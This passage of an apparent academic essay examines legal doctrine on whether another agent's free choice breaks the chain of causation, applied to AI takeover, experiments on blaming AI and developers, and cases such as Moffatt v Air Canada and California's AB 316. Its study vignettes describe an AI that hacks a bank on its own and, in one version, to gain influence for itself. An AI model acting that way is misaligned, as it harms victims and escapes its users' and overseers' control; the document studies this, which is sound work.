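These decisions support the foreseen-risk exception, under which a voluntary intervention does not break the chain of causation when it is the kind of act that the earlier agent had a duty to guard against. The agent need not have foreseen the act. The Borstal officers' legal position would have been the same if they had never thought of the danger, because they should have thought of it. Foresight without a duty is not enough, since Kennedy apparently knew that the heroin might kill Bosque, and Bosque's choice still broke the chain.

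American law has a similar exception. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, publishes "Restatements" that summarise the common law and are often followed by courts. Under section 449 of its second Restatement of Torts (1965), if someone is negligent partly because another person is likely to act in a certain way, they remain liable for the harm when that person does so, even if the act is a crime. Section 34 of the third Restatement (2010) is more general. Where an independent act or a force of nature is also a factual cause of the harm, it limits a person's liability to harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Whether the harm involved a thief or a falling tree, a court asks if that danger was one of the reasons for taking care.

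The argument for the exception is that, without it, a duty to guard against thieves would have no effect. Any theft would excuse the person who had failed to guard against it, so Stansbie would never have to pay for one.

The Lords relied on this argument in *Reeves* (1999). The police knew that Martin Lynch, a prisoner, was at risk of suicide, and he hanged himself in his cell. The police admitted breaching their duty to take care of him but denied that the breach had caused his death. The trial judge had found that Lynch was of sound mind, so unlike Corr, who jumped from the car park, he seems to have made a fully voluntary choice. The Lords still held that the police had caused his death. Lord Hoffmann thought it self-contradictory to impose a duty to prevent an act and then say that the act cut off responsibility for breaching the duty. But the Lords also treated Lynch as partly responsible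 and halved the damages, which suggests they thought both he and the police had caused the death.

This argument is persuasive about who must answer for the harm, but less so about who caused it. A legislature could give Stansbie's duty some force without saying that he caused anything, for example by fining people who leave other people's doors unlocked. It could also make him bear the risk of theft, as the law makes an employer bear the risk of a van driver's mistakes. The Borstal officers' duty already had some force, because on the assumed facts they had committed a disciplinary offence whether or not the yacht's owners could sue.

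The argument also works best when a duty exists almost entirely to guard against other people's choices, as a duty to lock a front door does. But a wall around a diesel tank also contains leaks from a rusty pipe, so a duty to build one would still be useful even if strangers' acts always excused the owner. *Empress Car* therefore needs further support, which Lord Hoffmann tried to provide with a theory of causation.

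### How likely the act must be

The exception would cover far too much if an intervention only had to be possible, because almost any crime is possible. Lord Reid illustrated this in *Dorset Yacht* with a lottery. Someone who buys a ticket can foresee winning a large prize, because somebody has to win it, but nobody would call the prize a natural and probable result of buying the ticket. He concluded that a human intervention breaks the chain unless it was "very likely to happen". If an act is likely enough, he thought, it makes no difference whether it is innocent or criminal. He accepted that a break is easier to find when the later agent is an adult than when it is a child, but said this was the only distinction between them.

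One of the two precedents he relied on was a Scottish case of 1889. A promoter had advertised that a balloon would come down at a recreation ground. It came down in a field on a neighbouring farm, and the crowd rushed in after it, breaking gates and fences and trampling the crops. The promoter said he had not wanted the crowd and was not responsible for what outsiders did. The judges let the claim against him go ahead because a crowd was exactly what his advertisement would attract, and any balloon that missed the recreation ground would probably land on somebody's crops.

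Weinrib, in *Causation, Care and Criminals*, writes that Lord Reid's replacement of foreseeability with likelihood "cannot fail to startle", and points out that Lord Reid relied on only two of the many cases on intervening acts. His test also works awkwardly for dangers that are unlikely but terrible. Suppose the guard at a laboratory that stores smallpox leaves the door open, and there is a one in a hundred chance that somebody will steal a sample and release it. The guard has been extremely careless. But a theft with a one in a hundred chance is not very likely, so if it happened, Lord Reid's test would treat the thief as breaking the chain of causation.

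Section 449 gives the opposite answer, because even a small chance of that theft is enough to make the guard negligent. This fits the purpose of the exception better. People have a duty to guard against some unlikely acts because the acts would be so harmful, and the duty would be just as empty if those acts excused its breach. (The difference would obviously matter to a developer who thought a takeover possible but improbable.)

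Later judges had other doubts about Lord Reid's test. In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), a council's contractors had broken a water main and damaged Mrs Lamb's house. While it stood empty, squatters moved in and did nearly £30,000 of further damage. The first judge applied Lord Reid's words and decided that this damage was too remote for her to recover from the council. The Court of Appeal reached the same result, but its judges gave different reasons. Lord Denning thought the test would make people liable too often. He observed that an escaped convict is very likely to break into a house, but he did not think the Home Office should have to compensate every householder burgled by one. Lord Justice Oliver suggested that when the defendant has no control over the later agent, courts might sometimes require something close to inevitability.

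### Whose job it is to stop somebody else

The exception applies only to people who had a duty to guard against the later act, and most people have no such duty. In *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in 1987, a retailer had bought a disused cinema that it meant to demolish and replace with a supermarket. Contractors left the building secure in June 1976, but vandals broke in and damaged the fittings, and nobody told the owners. On 5 July a fire that vandals had started in the cinema spread to neighbouring properties. The owners were not liable because they did not know of any fire risk from the state of the cinema, according to *The Times*'s report, *Duty to neighbouring properties* (1987).

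The judges explained this in different ways. According to a summary of *Maloco v Littlewoods*, the companion appeal, Lord Mackay held that the more unpredictable the conduct, the more probable it must be before a court can call the resulting loss reasonably foreseeable. Lord Goff relied instead on the principle that people have no general duty to prevent others from deliberately doing harm. He recognised four kinds of exception, which may arise when a person has taken on responsibility for the victim, has control over the wrongdoer, has created a danger that somebody else could set off, or is responsible for property that others may use to cause damage.

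Stansbie seems to be in the first group, since he was working in the house under an agreement with Troman. The Borstal officers are in the second. Lord Pearson, another of the judges in *Dorset Yacht*, said of them that "control imports responsibility" (quoted in vLex's *Perl (P) (Exporters) Ltd v Camden London Borough Council*). In *Perl*, thieves got into a council's empty flat and broke through the wall into the business next door. The council had no control over the thieves and had promised the business nothing, and it was not liable.

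A 2021 case falls somewhere between the decorator's and the council's. According to the judgment on the National Archives website, a visitor called Jeffrey unlocked a door to a large, dark, empty property, turned off the burglar alarm and went to inspect the upper floors, leaving nobody to watch the entrance. The owner said that an intruder came in and that a fire followed. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim to go to trial. A surveyor or architect who forgets to mention a broken lock has only failed to help, but Jeffrey removed the protection against intruders, which makes it easier to accept that he had a duty to guard against them.

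Even someone with control over dangerous people may release them without being responsible for what they do. Lord Reid discussed an open Borstal with some 290 trainees, from which there had been 172 escapes in a year. The authorities gave trainees this freedom because they believed it helped to reform them. He said that they had to weigh this benefit against the danger to the neighbours, and would not be liable if they did so with due care. So even a practically certain crime need not be attributable to those who made it possible, if they had good enough reason to take the risk. The Borstal officers in *Dorset Yacht* did not have this defence, because they went to bed when they had no discretion to do so.

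This makes the exception harder to use outside a courtroom, because it covers what follows once somebody has a duty to guard against another agent's choice, but not who has that duty. Decorators get theirs from contracts, and Borstal officers from prison rules. Applying the exception to a moral question would first require an argument that somebody has a moral duty, and Lord Goff's four situations suggest what that argument might look like.

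### Falling in and being pushed

The exception resembles a broader principle, the *harm-within-the-risk test*, which holds people responsible only for the types of harm whose risk made their conduct wrongful. Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin. The can doesn't explode, but it cuts a bystander's toe, and the bystander bleeds to death. Carrying nitroglycerin carelessly is wrong because it might explode, so under the test the carrier isn't responsible for the death, even though dropping the can caused it.

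The test's answer can depend on how the risk is described. Honoré asks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy whether the risk of falling into a canal differs from the risk of being pushed into it. If blocking the footpath was wrong because people might end up in the canal, then the woman's injury is within the risk however she got there. But if it was wrong because people slip on wet towpaths, then being thrown in by a passer-by is a different risk.

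One way to choose is to ask why a careful person would have kept the path clear. If the canal were deserted and its slippery edge were the only danger, nobody would have given attackers as a reason. If robbers were known to wait there at night, they might have been the main reason to keep walkers away. The test would give different answers in the two places, which seems right. But it only works if people agree on why the conduct was wrong, and there may be several reasons of different strengths.

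*Watson v Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910) shows how much can depend on how the risk is described. A railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol into the streets, and three hours later a man named Duerr lit the vapour with a match. The explosion threw the plaintiff out of bed and wrecked his house. Duerr said he had been lighting a cigar, but witnesses said he had no cigar, that the railway had dismissed him that morning, and that he had told his friends, "Let us go and set the damn thing on fire." The court held that the railway would be liable if Duerr had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously, because malice would have been so unexpected. An explosion was certainly within the risk of spilling petrol, so the court was evidently describing the risk more narrowly, to include careless smokers but not arsonists.

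Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, uses *Watson* to explain why courts often treat later agents differently according to what they are trying to do. If someone reacts to a danger by trying to reduce it, courts tend to ask whether each step was extraordinary given the one before. In a Louisiana case, a truck driver had parked on a dark road without warning lights, and a couple crashed into the truck. A bystander who pulled them out found a pistol in their car and handed it to the husband, who was delirious from the crash and shot him. The court held the truck driver's employers liable, although it admitted that no driver could have expected this. If the later agent is exploiting the danger, courts instead look forward from the original carelessness and ask whether somebody should have foreseen the crime. An exploiter therefore breaks the chain of causation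 more easily than a clumsy or confused rescuer does, unless the exploitation was foreseeable.

Wright also thinks the harm-within-the-risk test focuses on the wrong thing. He says academics like it, but the decisions fit a different rule, based on whether the danger that made the conduct wrongful had arisen and was still continuing when the harm occurred. A gunshot would be hard to describe as the kind of harm that makes parking without lights negligent, but the rescue was still part of the emergency that the parked truck had created.

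Moore argues, more basically, that the test solves what he calls the "fit problem" rather than measuring causation. The fit problem arises because what people do often differs from what they had in mind. Suppose a man swings a stick at a woman, intending to put out her left eye. She turns her head, and the blow takes off her right ear. Nobody doubts that he caused the loss, but before deciding how guilty he is, a court has to decide whether losing an ear is close enough to the harm he intended. The test compares an outcome with a state of mind, or with the risk that made conduct careless, so it measures how well the person's fault matches the result.

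He supports this with cases where the test and the usual legal doctrines disagree. If someone gives a small blow to a man with an unusually thin skull and he dies, the law treats the blow as the cause of his death, though death was not the harm that made the blow wrongful. Conversely, the guard's death in the prison-wall case was plainly within the risk the bomber foresaw, but the standard doctrine excuses the bomber because a stranger relit the fuse. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal code for American states, adopts the test but adds that a harm must not be "too remote or accidental" in how it occurs. Moore reads this addition as an admission that the test overlooks intervening causes.

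Moore seems right about the test, but his examples count less against the foreseen-risk exception. The exception requires that the harm match the risk and that the later agent's *act* be of the kind the earlier agent had to guard against. The bomber foresaw a guard's death, but he presumably had no reason to consider that a passer-by might relight the fuse. If he had left the bomb where people were known to relight fuses, the exception might well apply. That would leave open whether it applied because he had caused the death or because the law had some other reason to hold him liable.

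### Causing and occasioning

The judges in these cases mostly spoke as if the careless party had caused the harm. Hart and Honoré's distinction between causing and occasioning allows another reading, in which Stansbie gave the thief an opportunity and the thief alone caused the loss. Stansbie has to pay because he had a duty not to provide such opportunities. Honoré's entry lists providing opportunities, along with advising, encouraging and permitting, among many relationships on which the law bases responsibility. He says we would naturally describe a person who coerces or deceives another as having caused the other to act. In other cases we would not, though the weaker relationship resembles a causal one in some ways. He adds that when somebody breaches a legal duty to prevent harm, people would ordinarily say that he did not prevent it, rather than that he caused it.

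This explains why the decorator had to pay without making him a partner in the theft, which remains the thief's own doing. It also distinguishes occasioning a harm from merely being a but-for condition of it. The builder who put a door in Troman's house also made it possible for someone to walk through it, but did not occasion the theft, because putting in a door did not neglect a precaution against thieves.

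However, Tucker called the thief's entry a direct result of the negligence, and Lord Reid said the officers' negligence would have caused the damage. This is awkward for Hart and Honoré, who use judges' decisions as evidence of ordinary causal thinking. They could answer that a judge who wants to award damages has to fit the reasons into the law's standard formula, which uses the word "cause". This is plausible, but the same reasoning weakens every other case they cite. On Lipton's reading, they also did not always keep the two ideas apart. His reconstruction of their rules makes the owner of the unlocked car in New York a cause of its theft because thieves commonly exploit unlocked cars.

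Wright thinks the exception concerns the limits of responsibility, not causation. In his account, people must have caused a harm to be responsible for it, and the doctrine of superseding causes then limits their responsibility for harm they did cause. An intervening act limits responsibility only if the harm would not have happened without it and it was highly unexpected, so a foreseeable crime does not. He cites a Virginia railway that carried a young woman almost a mile past her stop and left her to walk back at night through an unsettled area, where two men raped her. The court held that the railway's negligence was a proximate cause of the attack. On Wright's view, the railway was a cause of the attack as soon as it happened, and the foreseeability of such attacks meant only that the railway had no excuse.

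On this view, as on any minimalist one, A helped to cause the forest fire, and the exception makes no difference to who caused what. At most, B's petrol could have been unexpected enough to excuse A. The wording of the Restatements fits this view fairly well, since section 449 is about when an actor stays liable, and section 34 assumes that there were several factual causes and then limits liability for them.

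*Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, a Federal Court of Australia speech by the judge James Edelman, describes a similar disagreement between judges in a case about a truck. Justice McHugh wanted courts to use the but-for test for causation and to make a separate value judgment about whether someone should be responsible for a harm that would not have happened without his act. Chief Justice Mason preferred a "common sense" approach to causation. They agreed that the truck driver was liable. Since people can agree completely about who must pay and still disagree about what caused the damage, the results of cases are a poor guide to this dispute.

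A drawback of Wright's view is that it makes an enormous number of people causes of nearly everything, including the doctor whose contraceptive advice led to the birth of a murderer. Wright can say that the doctor is not responsible, but someone who asks whose deed a murder was is not asking for a list of everyone who contributed. To answer that person, Wright would have to use his limits on responsibility, and he would then face the same question about when a later choice displaces an earlier one, now applied to responsibility instead of causation.

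Lord Hoffmann proposed a third answer in *Empress Car*, that common sense gives no single answer to a question about causation until we know why somebody is asking it. When the purpose is to attribute responsibility, a summary of the case quotes him as saying, "the answer will depend upon the rule by which the responsibility is being attributed". His example was a man who leaves a radio in his car overnight and has it stolen. For the purposes of the thief's trial, the thief caused the loss and could hardly defend himself by blaming the owner. But the man's wife, who has seen this happen before, may say it was his own fault for leaving the radio there, and for the purposes of that conversation, his carelessness caused the loss.

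*Stansbie* works in the same way. In a prosecution of the thief, the cause of the loss would be the thief's deliberate act, not the open door. When Troman sues the decorator, the decorator's negligence is the cause, because he had a duty to keep thieves out. In *Empress Car* the rule was a strict offence meant to protect rivers, and Lord Hoffmann thought that Parliament must have wanted companies to bear the consequences of ordinary interference with their tanks. According to a summary of the guidance in InforMEA, a database of environmental law, magistrates should ask whether the stranger's act was ordinary or extraordinary, and can find that the company did not cause the pollution only if the act was extraordinary. Vandalism can be ordinary even if nobody could have predicted that a particular person would open a particular tap.

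This reasoning had alarming results when prosecutors and judges applied it elsewhere. In *Finlay* (2003), another case about a heroin injection, the Court of Appeal upheld a manslaughter conviction partly because there is nothing extraordinary about a drug user injecting a drug that someone has prepared for him. In *Kennedy*, the Lords rejected that reasoning and said that *Empress Car* had not laid down general rules about causation in criminal law. That fits Lord Hoffmann's theory quite well, since he had said that different rules could require different answers about causation. But it makes *Empress Car* weak evidence of what anyone would say caused a death.

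*Kennedy* is also a problem for the view that the foreseen-risk exception applies everywhere. The law forbids people to supply heroin largely because others will inject it and come to harm. Bosque's injection was therefore close to what made the supply wrongful, yet the Lords held that it broke the chain of causation. One explanation is that a ban on supplying a drug does not give the supplier a duty to protect each adult customer from his own choices. Another is that criminal courts are less willing than civil courts to call someone a killer because of what another person chose to do. The first explanation would still allow the exception when the victims never chose to take the risk, but the second would limit it even then.

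A more general difficulty with Lord Hoffmann's view is that people usually think causing a harm is a reason for being responsible for it. If we have to consult the rule of responsibility before we can say who caused the harm, it is hard to see how causation could be a reason for applying the rule. He later seems to have preferred more modest wording. In a note for an insurance case, the insurers Ecclesiastical and MS Amlin quote him as saying outside court that it would be better to speak of the "causal requirements" of a legal rule. He accepted there that courts normally give these requirements a standard meaning, such as the but-for test, and that departures from it need explaining. This sounds more like a theory of what each rule requires in addition to causation than a theory of what causation is.

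Honoré's position suggests a way to choose between these views. He writes that limits set by the purposes of legal rules "cannot be regarded as causal", because they vary between branches of the law and between countries. If Parliament had repealed the pollution offence the day before someone opened the tap, the company could not have been convicted, but the diesel would have reached the river in the same way. If such limits are not causal, exceptions to them that depend on a rule's purpose should not be causal either. By this reasoning, the three cases show that people can have to answer for another agent's free choice, and that those people were more than incidentally involved. The cases do not by themselves show that the choice was any less the cause of what followed. A judge who agreed with Lord Hoffmann would reply that the dispute was about whose pollution it was, not how the diesel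 reached the river.

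## The AI told to make money: how people assign causation

Hart and Honoré used their own sense of ordinary language to work out how people think about causes, then checked whether the same principles explained court decisions. Psychologists can test ordinary judgment by experiment. They tell people a story in which something goes wrong, ask how much each agent caused it, and then change a detail to see whether the answers change. If people still treat an earlier agent as a cause after somebody else has freely chosen the harm, the doctrine loses much of its support. And even if people treat human choices as Hart and Honoré say, they might not treat an AI's choice the same way.

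### What people say about human choices

The early findings mostly favoured Hart and Honoré. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments on chains of events that ended badly, and participants thought voluntary acts explained the outcomes better than physical causes did. Changes in probability generally didn't predict this preference, which depended more on how far participants thought society could control each kind of cause. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, found that people rate intentional actions as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional actions or physical events. According to Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, people tend to pick the most recent cause in a chain of physical events, but trace causality back through the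 chain if an earlier cause was a human action.

Summers uses this research to answer the complaint that Hart and Honoré only described how lawyers talk. He reports that when McClure and colleagues tested the forest fire example, participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to a wind that did the same.

He also thinks the doctrine needs refining. Hart and Honoré said that people pick out abnormal conditions as causes, but people also pick out conduct that breaks a rule, even when the conduct is common. In one experiment, a university department let its administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but expected professors to buy their own. In practice, both groups usually took pens. One morning a professor and an assistant each took one, and later the receptionist had none left when she needed to write down a message. Participants agreed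 that the professor had caused the problem (2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3) and tended to deny that the assistant had (−1.2). By the same reasoning, a developer that broke a safety rule would probably seem more of a cause than one that kept it, even if breaking it were common in the industry.

Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Some think people imagine the professor obeying the rule and notice that there would have been a pen left. Others think people's blame of the professor influences their view of what he caused. Summers warns judges about the second possibility because the people it affects do not notice it. Someone who says a reckless developer caused a takeover may partly be expressing how much they blame the developer.

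The evidence for the "free, deliberate and informed" test is uneven. Summers finds support for the requirement that the later agent be informed, but contradictory results on whether the agent must intend the consequences. As of 2018, he knew of no experiments on pressures such as panic or legal duty, which were important in *Pagett*.

### Does one agent's choice make another less of a cause?

People could think that B's petrol explains the forest fire better than a gust of wind would, and still think that A caused the fire. To test for displacement, researchers have to check whether people rate A as less of a cause. *Causal Superseding*, by Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, mentions several earlier studies in which people judged the first agent in a chain to be less of a cause when the second agent acted voluntarily.

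In their own experiments, Kominsky and colleagues varied whether the other agent did something wrong. In one story, Sue buys the left-hand bookend of a pair, and her husband Bill either buys or steals the right-hand one from a friend. When Bill bought his, participants gave Sue an average of 4.40 out of 7 for causing the couple to own the pair. When he stole it, they gave her 3.37, although she had done the same thing. Kominsky and colleagues' explanation is that when Bill steals the bookend, people readily imagine him not stealing it, in which case Sue's purchase would not have been enough to complete the pair.

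This explanation predicts that the effect will disappear when one agent's act is enough by itself, and in another story it did. Suzy and Billy arrive at work together and set off a motion detector. When the detector needed two people, Suzy's rating fell from 4.11 to 2.46 if Billy had orders to stay away. When one person was enough, Billy's disobedience made almost no difference to her rating (4.62 and 4.53).

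A takeover is like the detector that needs two people, since the developer must release the system and the system must decide to kill. So the wrongness of the AI's decision might well make the developer seem less of a cause. But people still rated Suzy as a cause to some degree, even though she had done nothing wrong, and the developer may have done something wrong.

Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, tested a case with two guilty people. Adam finds Ben online, meets him and gives him detailed instructions for attacking a woman. Ben attacks her, and she dies of her injuries. Ninety British participants rated how causally responsible each man was, from 0 to 100, and gave Ben 89.9 and Adam 75.0. As far as the story goes, Adam used no threats or lies and had no authority over Ben, so on Hart and Honoré's view the death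 should be Ben's doing and not Adam's. Participants agreed that Ben was the greater cause, but they still saw Adam as a major cause.

In a second study, some participants read that Veronica survived with a permanently damaged leg and later died when the injury made her fall downstairs. Both men's ratings were lower in this version but stayed above 75. This result is weaker evidence about the doctrine, because a fall isn't a free choice.

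### An AI hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, put an AI in the place of the second agent. They recruited English speakers in the UK and the US through Prolific, an online research platform. The first study had 50 participants, and the other four had about 160 each. Participants read a short story and rated each agent from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the harm, how blameworthy it was and how far it could have foreseen what happened. Participants also rated how likely the harm would have been without that agent's contribution.

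In the basic story, an ordinary user named Henry Brown asks a powerful AI system, which has millions of users, to "generate money quickly". He does not mention hacking or any other crime. The AI considers several options, decides by itself that hacking is the best one, and hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants gave the AI an average rating of 80.4 for causing the losses, against 42.2 for Brown. They also rated the AI as more blameworthy (78.4 against 45) and better able to foresee the result (67.9 against 38.1).

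Hart and Honoré would predict roughly this result if the AI's decision counted as a free act. But the AI was also the last to act and the only one to do anything illegal, and either fact could explain the result. Of the participants' written reasons, 26% referred to intent or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to a broken norm.

The second study compared three levels of AI agency:

- *Low*: Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at Zonda National Bank, and it does so.
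- *Medium*: Brown asks only for money, and the AI decides to hack the bank, as in the first study.
- *High*: Brown merely tells the AI about his political projects and his hope of raising funds for a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence over society, which it has come to value, and hacks the bank for itself.

At the low level, participants rated Brown as the greater cause, by 82.0 to 62.2, even though the AI still carried out the hack. So acting last was not enough for participants to see the AI as the main cause. At the medium level, they rated the AI higher, by 79.5 to 50.9.

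Brown's change from a criminal into somebody with an innocent request might explain the whole fall in his rating, even though the fall looks like displacement. Comparing the medium and high levels is more informative, because Brown is innocent in both while the AI is much more independent at the high level. If a freer choice displaced earlier causes more thoroughly, Brown's rating should have fallen again. It hardly moved, from 50.9 to 48.0, and the AI's was 78.1. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference between the two levels on any measure.

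The high level most closely matches a takeover, since the AI seeks power for a purpose that nobody gave it. Participants blamed the AI more than Brown here (73.2 against 49.4), but apparently saw little difference between an AI that chooses its own goal and one that chooses only the means. Under Moore's independence condition, these cases would differ, because Brown supplied the motive of making money in only one of the two stories.

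Brown's 48.0 also shows that a rating near the middle of the scale may mean little more than that somebody was involved. He had only talked about his plans, which no court would call a cause of the theft, and participants thought it fairly likely (48.3 out of 100) that the losses would have happened without him.

### The same act by a human and by an AI

In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. In one story the AI told Brown to make money by hacking the bank, and he did it without help. In the other it told him only to make money, and he was the one who chose to hack the bank. The table sets the causation ratings from this study beside those from the second, so each row compares a human and an AI that made the same contribution.

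| What the agent did | Rating if human | Rating if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Hacked the bank as told | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Chose to hack the bank | 92.7 | 79.5 |

People rated the human as more of a cause in every role. The gap is smallest in the last row, where the agent makes its own decision. Following orders reduced the AI's rating much more than it reduced Brown's. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an obedient AI as a mechanism that passes on its user's will, whereas a man can refuse a criminal instruction, so his compliance suggests that he shares the criminal aim.

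In the third row, Brown's rating was 50.9 when the AI chose the crime, and the AI's rating was 27.4 when Brown chose it. This may be because an AI's choice displaces an earlier agent less than a human's choice does. It may also be because the earlier agent is human in one story and an AI in the other, and people give AIs lower ratings anyway. A story in which one human asks another to make money would help to separate these explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

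Other studies have had different results on whether people blame AI more or less than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that people blamed self-driving systems more than humans. Malle and colleagues (2015) found that people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to make the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma. But Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people reading a story about agriculture blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. In healthcare, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found little difference.

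Part of the disagreement may come from what each study compares. In the bank stories, people blame the AI more than the user in the same story, but less than they would blame a human who did what the AI did. The comparison with a human matters more for the doctrine, because the question is whether an AI's choice can break causal responsibility as a human's choice can.

The review also covers Joo (2024), who found that people who perceive more of a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable. If this applies to developers too, a company whose system seemed to have a mind could more easily persuade the public that the system was at fault. On Véliz's view, blaming the system would be a mistake if it had no experiences.

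### When the developer is in the story

The fourth study added the company that made the AI to the story. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer's tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the developer had not done enough security testing, and experts said proper tests could have revealed the problem beforehand. Brown had also gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

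When the AI chose the hack, participants rated the developer 81.8 for causation, the AI 73.3 and Brown 38.1. The difference between the developer and the AI was not statistically significant, but participants clearly blamed the developer more than the AI (82.2 against 68.5). When Brown ordered the hack, participants rated him 85.7 for causation, the developer 77.9 and the AI 54.3.

In the story where the AI chose the crime, Brown's rating was about 13 points lower than in the version without the developer, even though he had also left the system unattended. The AI's rating fell by about 6 points, which was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human actor affects how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI.

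Participants rated the developer's causation about the same whether it had ignored a known danger or failed to look for one, although they thought it was better able to foresee the harm when it had seen the test results (80.8 against 61.7). This fits the foreseen-risk exception, which does not require the earlier agent to have actually foreseen the danger. But it is only weak support, because the user's instructions also differed between the two stories.

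The fifth study suggests some caution about Brown's lower rating. It left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, participants gave the tool 78.4, the model 68.7 and Brown only 25.0, about half his rating when the AI was a single system, even though he had done nothing different. People may have spread responsibility over whatever agents the story mentioned, though the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. If so, including the developer may have lowered Brown's rating partly because it gave participants another agent to hold responsible.

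### Can both be strong causes?

People rated both the AI and the developer as strong causes of the crime, and if anything the developer as the stronger one, even though the AI had chosen the crime for itself. Hart and Honoré say that B caused the forest fire and A did not. If people thought about AI this way, they would have given the developer a low rating.

A defender of the doctrine can say that people did not regard the AI as free enough to displace anyone else as a cause. This is possible, given how people discounted the AI in the role swap. But they also gave high ratings to both Adam and Ben, and to both humans in the experiment about the tourist and the murderous businessman, so the pattern is not unique to AI.

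A better defence is that the developer had neglected precautions against something very similar to what happened. Under the foreseen-risk exception, it would then remain responsible, as the decorator who left the door unlocked did, and the doctrine would predict the high rating. To test this, researchers would need a story about a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. If that developer's rating stayed near 80, the exception could not explain the result, but if it fell towards Brown's, the exception would look like a good description of ordinary judgment.

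The defender could also object to the scale, since someone might give two agents 80 for causation and still name only one when asked whose deed the theft was, which is the attributive question Honoré cared about. This objection seems fair, but it weakens the doctrine's claim to rest on ordinary language, because the experiments suggest that people are willing to use the word "cause" for both agents. A safer claim is that people have a sense of whose deed something was, but that this doesn't stop other agents from being causes.

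Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the "responsibility gap", the idea that people who deploy sufficiently autonomous systems may no longer be responsible for what the systems do. The results show that people are willing to hold developers responsible, but can't show that they are right to. Someone who believes in the gap could reply that the participants were looking for a human to blame.

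A takeover would differ greatly from these stories. Participants in two rich countries judged an imaginary theft, and Carro and Lagnado say the findings may not apply to other people or settings. None of their stories included both the developer and the AI that sought power for itself, the two agents who matter most in a takeover. The developer may also have seemed a more useful answer because it can repay the victims of a theft, which an AI presumably cannot. After an extinction there would be nobody to repay. There would still be a practical reason to name the developer beforehand if McClure and colleagues are right that people favour causes that society can control.

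## Air Canada's chatbot, California's statute and the Medicare breach: how institutions treat AI autonomy

Participants in an experiment can name both an AI and its developer as causes of a crime without deciding who should answer for it. Institutions usually have to find somebody to pay, apologise or follow new rules. By the end of 2026, a Canadian tribunal, the California legislature and the Australian government had all considered whether an AI's own conduct relieved the humans behind it of responsibility. None decided that it did. They may have thought the humans had caused the harm, or they may only have wanted somebody to answer for it.

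### The bereavement fare

In 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could pay full fare and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. But the airline required passengers to apply before they flew, and it refused him the discount. He took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Air Canada said that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. It also said it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including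 the chatbot, and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

The phrase "separate legal entity" seems to be the tribunal's own summary of Air Canada's argument, although a BBC report attributed it to the airline. The tribunal qualified the phrase with "in effect" and complained that the airline had not explained its position.

The case is weak evidence about voluntary interventions. Nothing suggests that the chatbot meant to mislead Moffatt, and being a separate legal entity would not have made its answer free, deliberate or informed, since even small children are legal persons. If a human employee had made the same mistake, the airline would ordinarily still have had to pay, just as the van driver's employer does.

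The relevant later choice was Moffatt's own decision to buy the ticket. The tribunal found that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot and would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full fare. Because he made the decision without that information, it could not relieve the airline of responsibility.

### A defence that California abolished

In 2025 California State Assembly member Maggy Krell proposed AB 316, a bill to stop defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence, and cited Moffatt's case as a failed attempt. The governor signed the bill that October. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

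The statute added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it should include both a simple chatbot and an agent that can act for days without supervision.

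The final text of the bill allows any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and defendants can also present evidence that others were partly at fault. The California Chamber of Commerce and Technet, a technology industry group, had worried that the bill would exclude any evidence about an AI, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still present evidence against them. *AB 316* (2025), by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, explains that senators then amended the bill on 2 September to make this clearer.

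*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that controls a home's devices and starts a fire by turning on an electric stove while the resident is asleep. Under AB 316, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It could still try to show that faulty wiring started the fire, that the resident had disabled a safety switch, or that no careful developer would have anticipated such behaviour.

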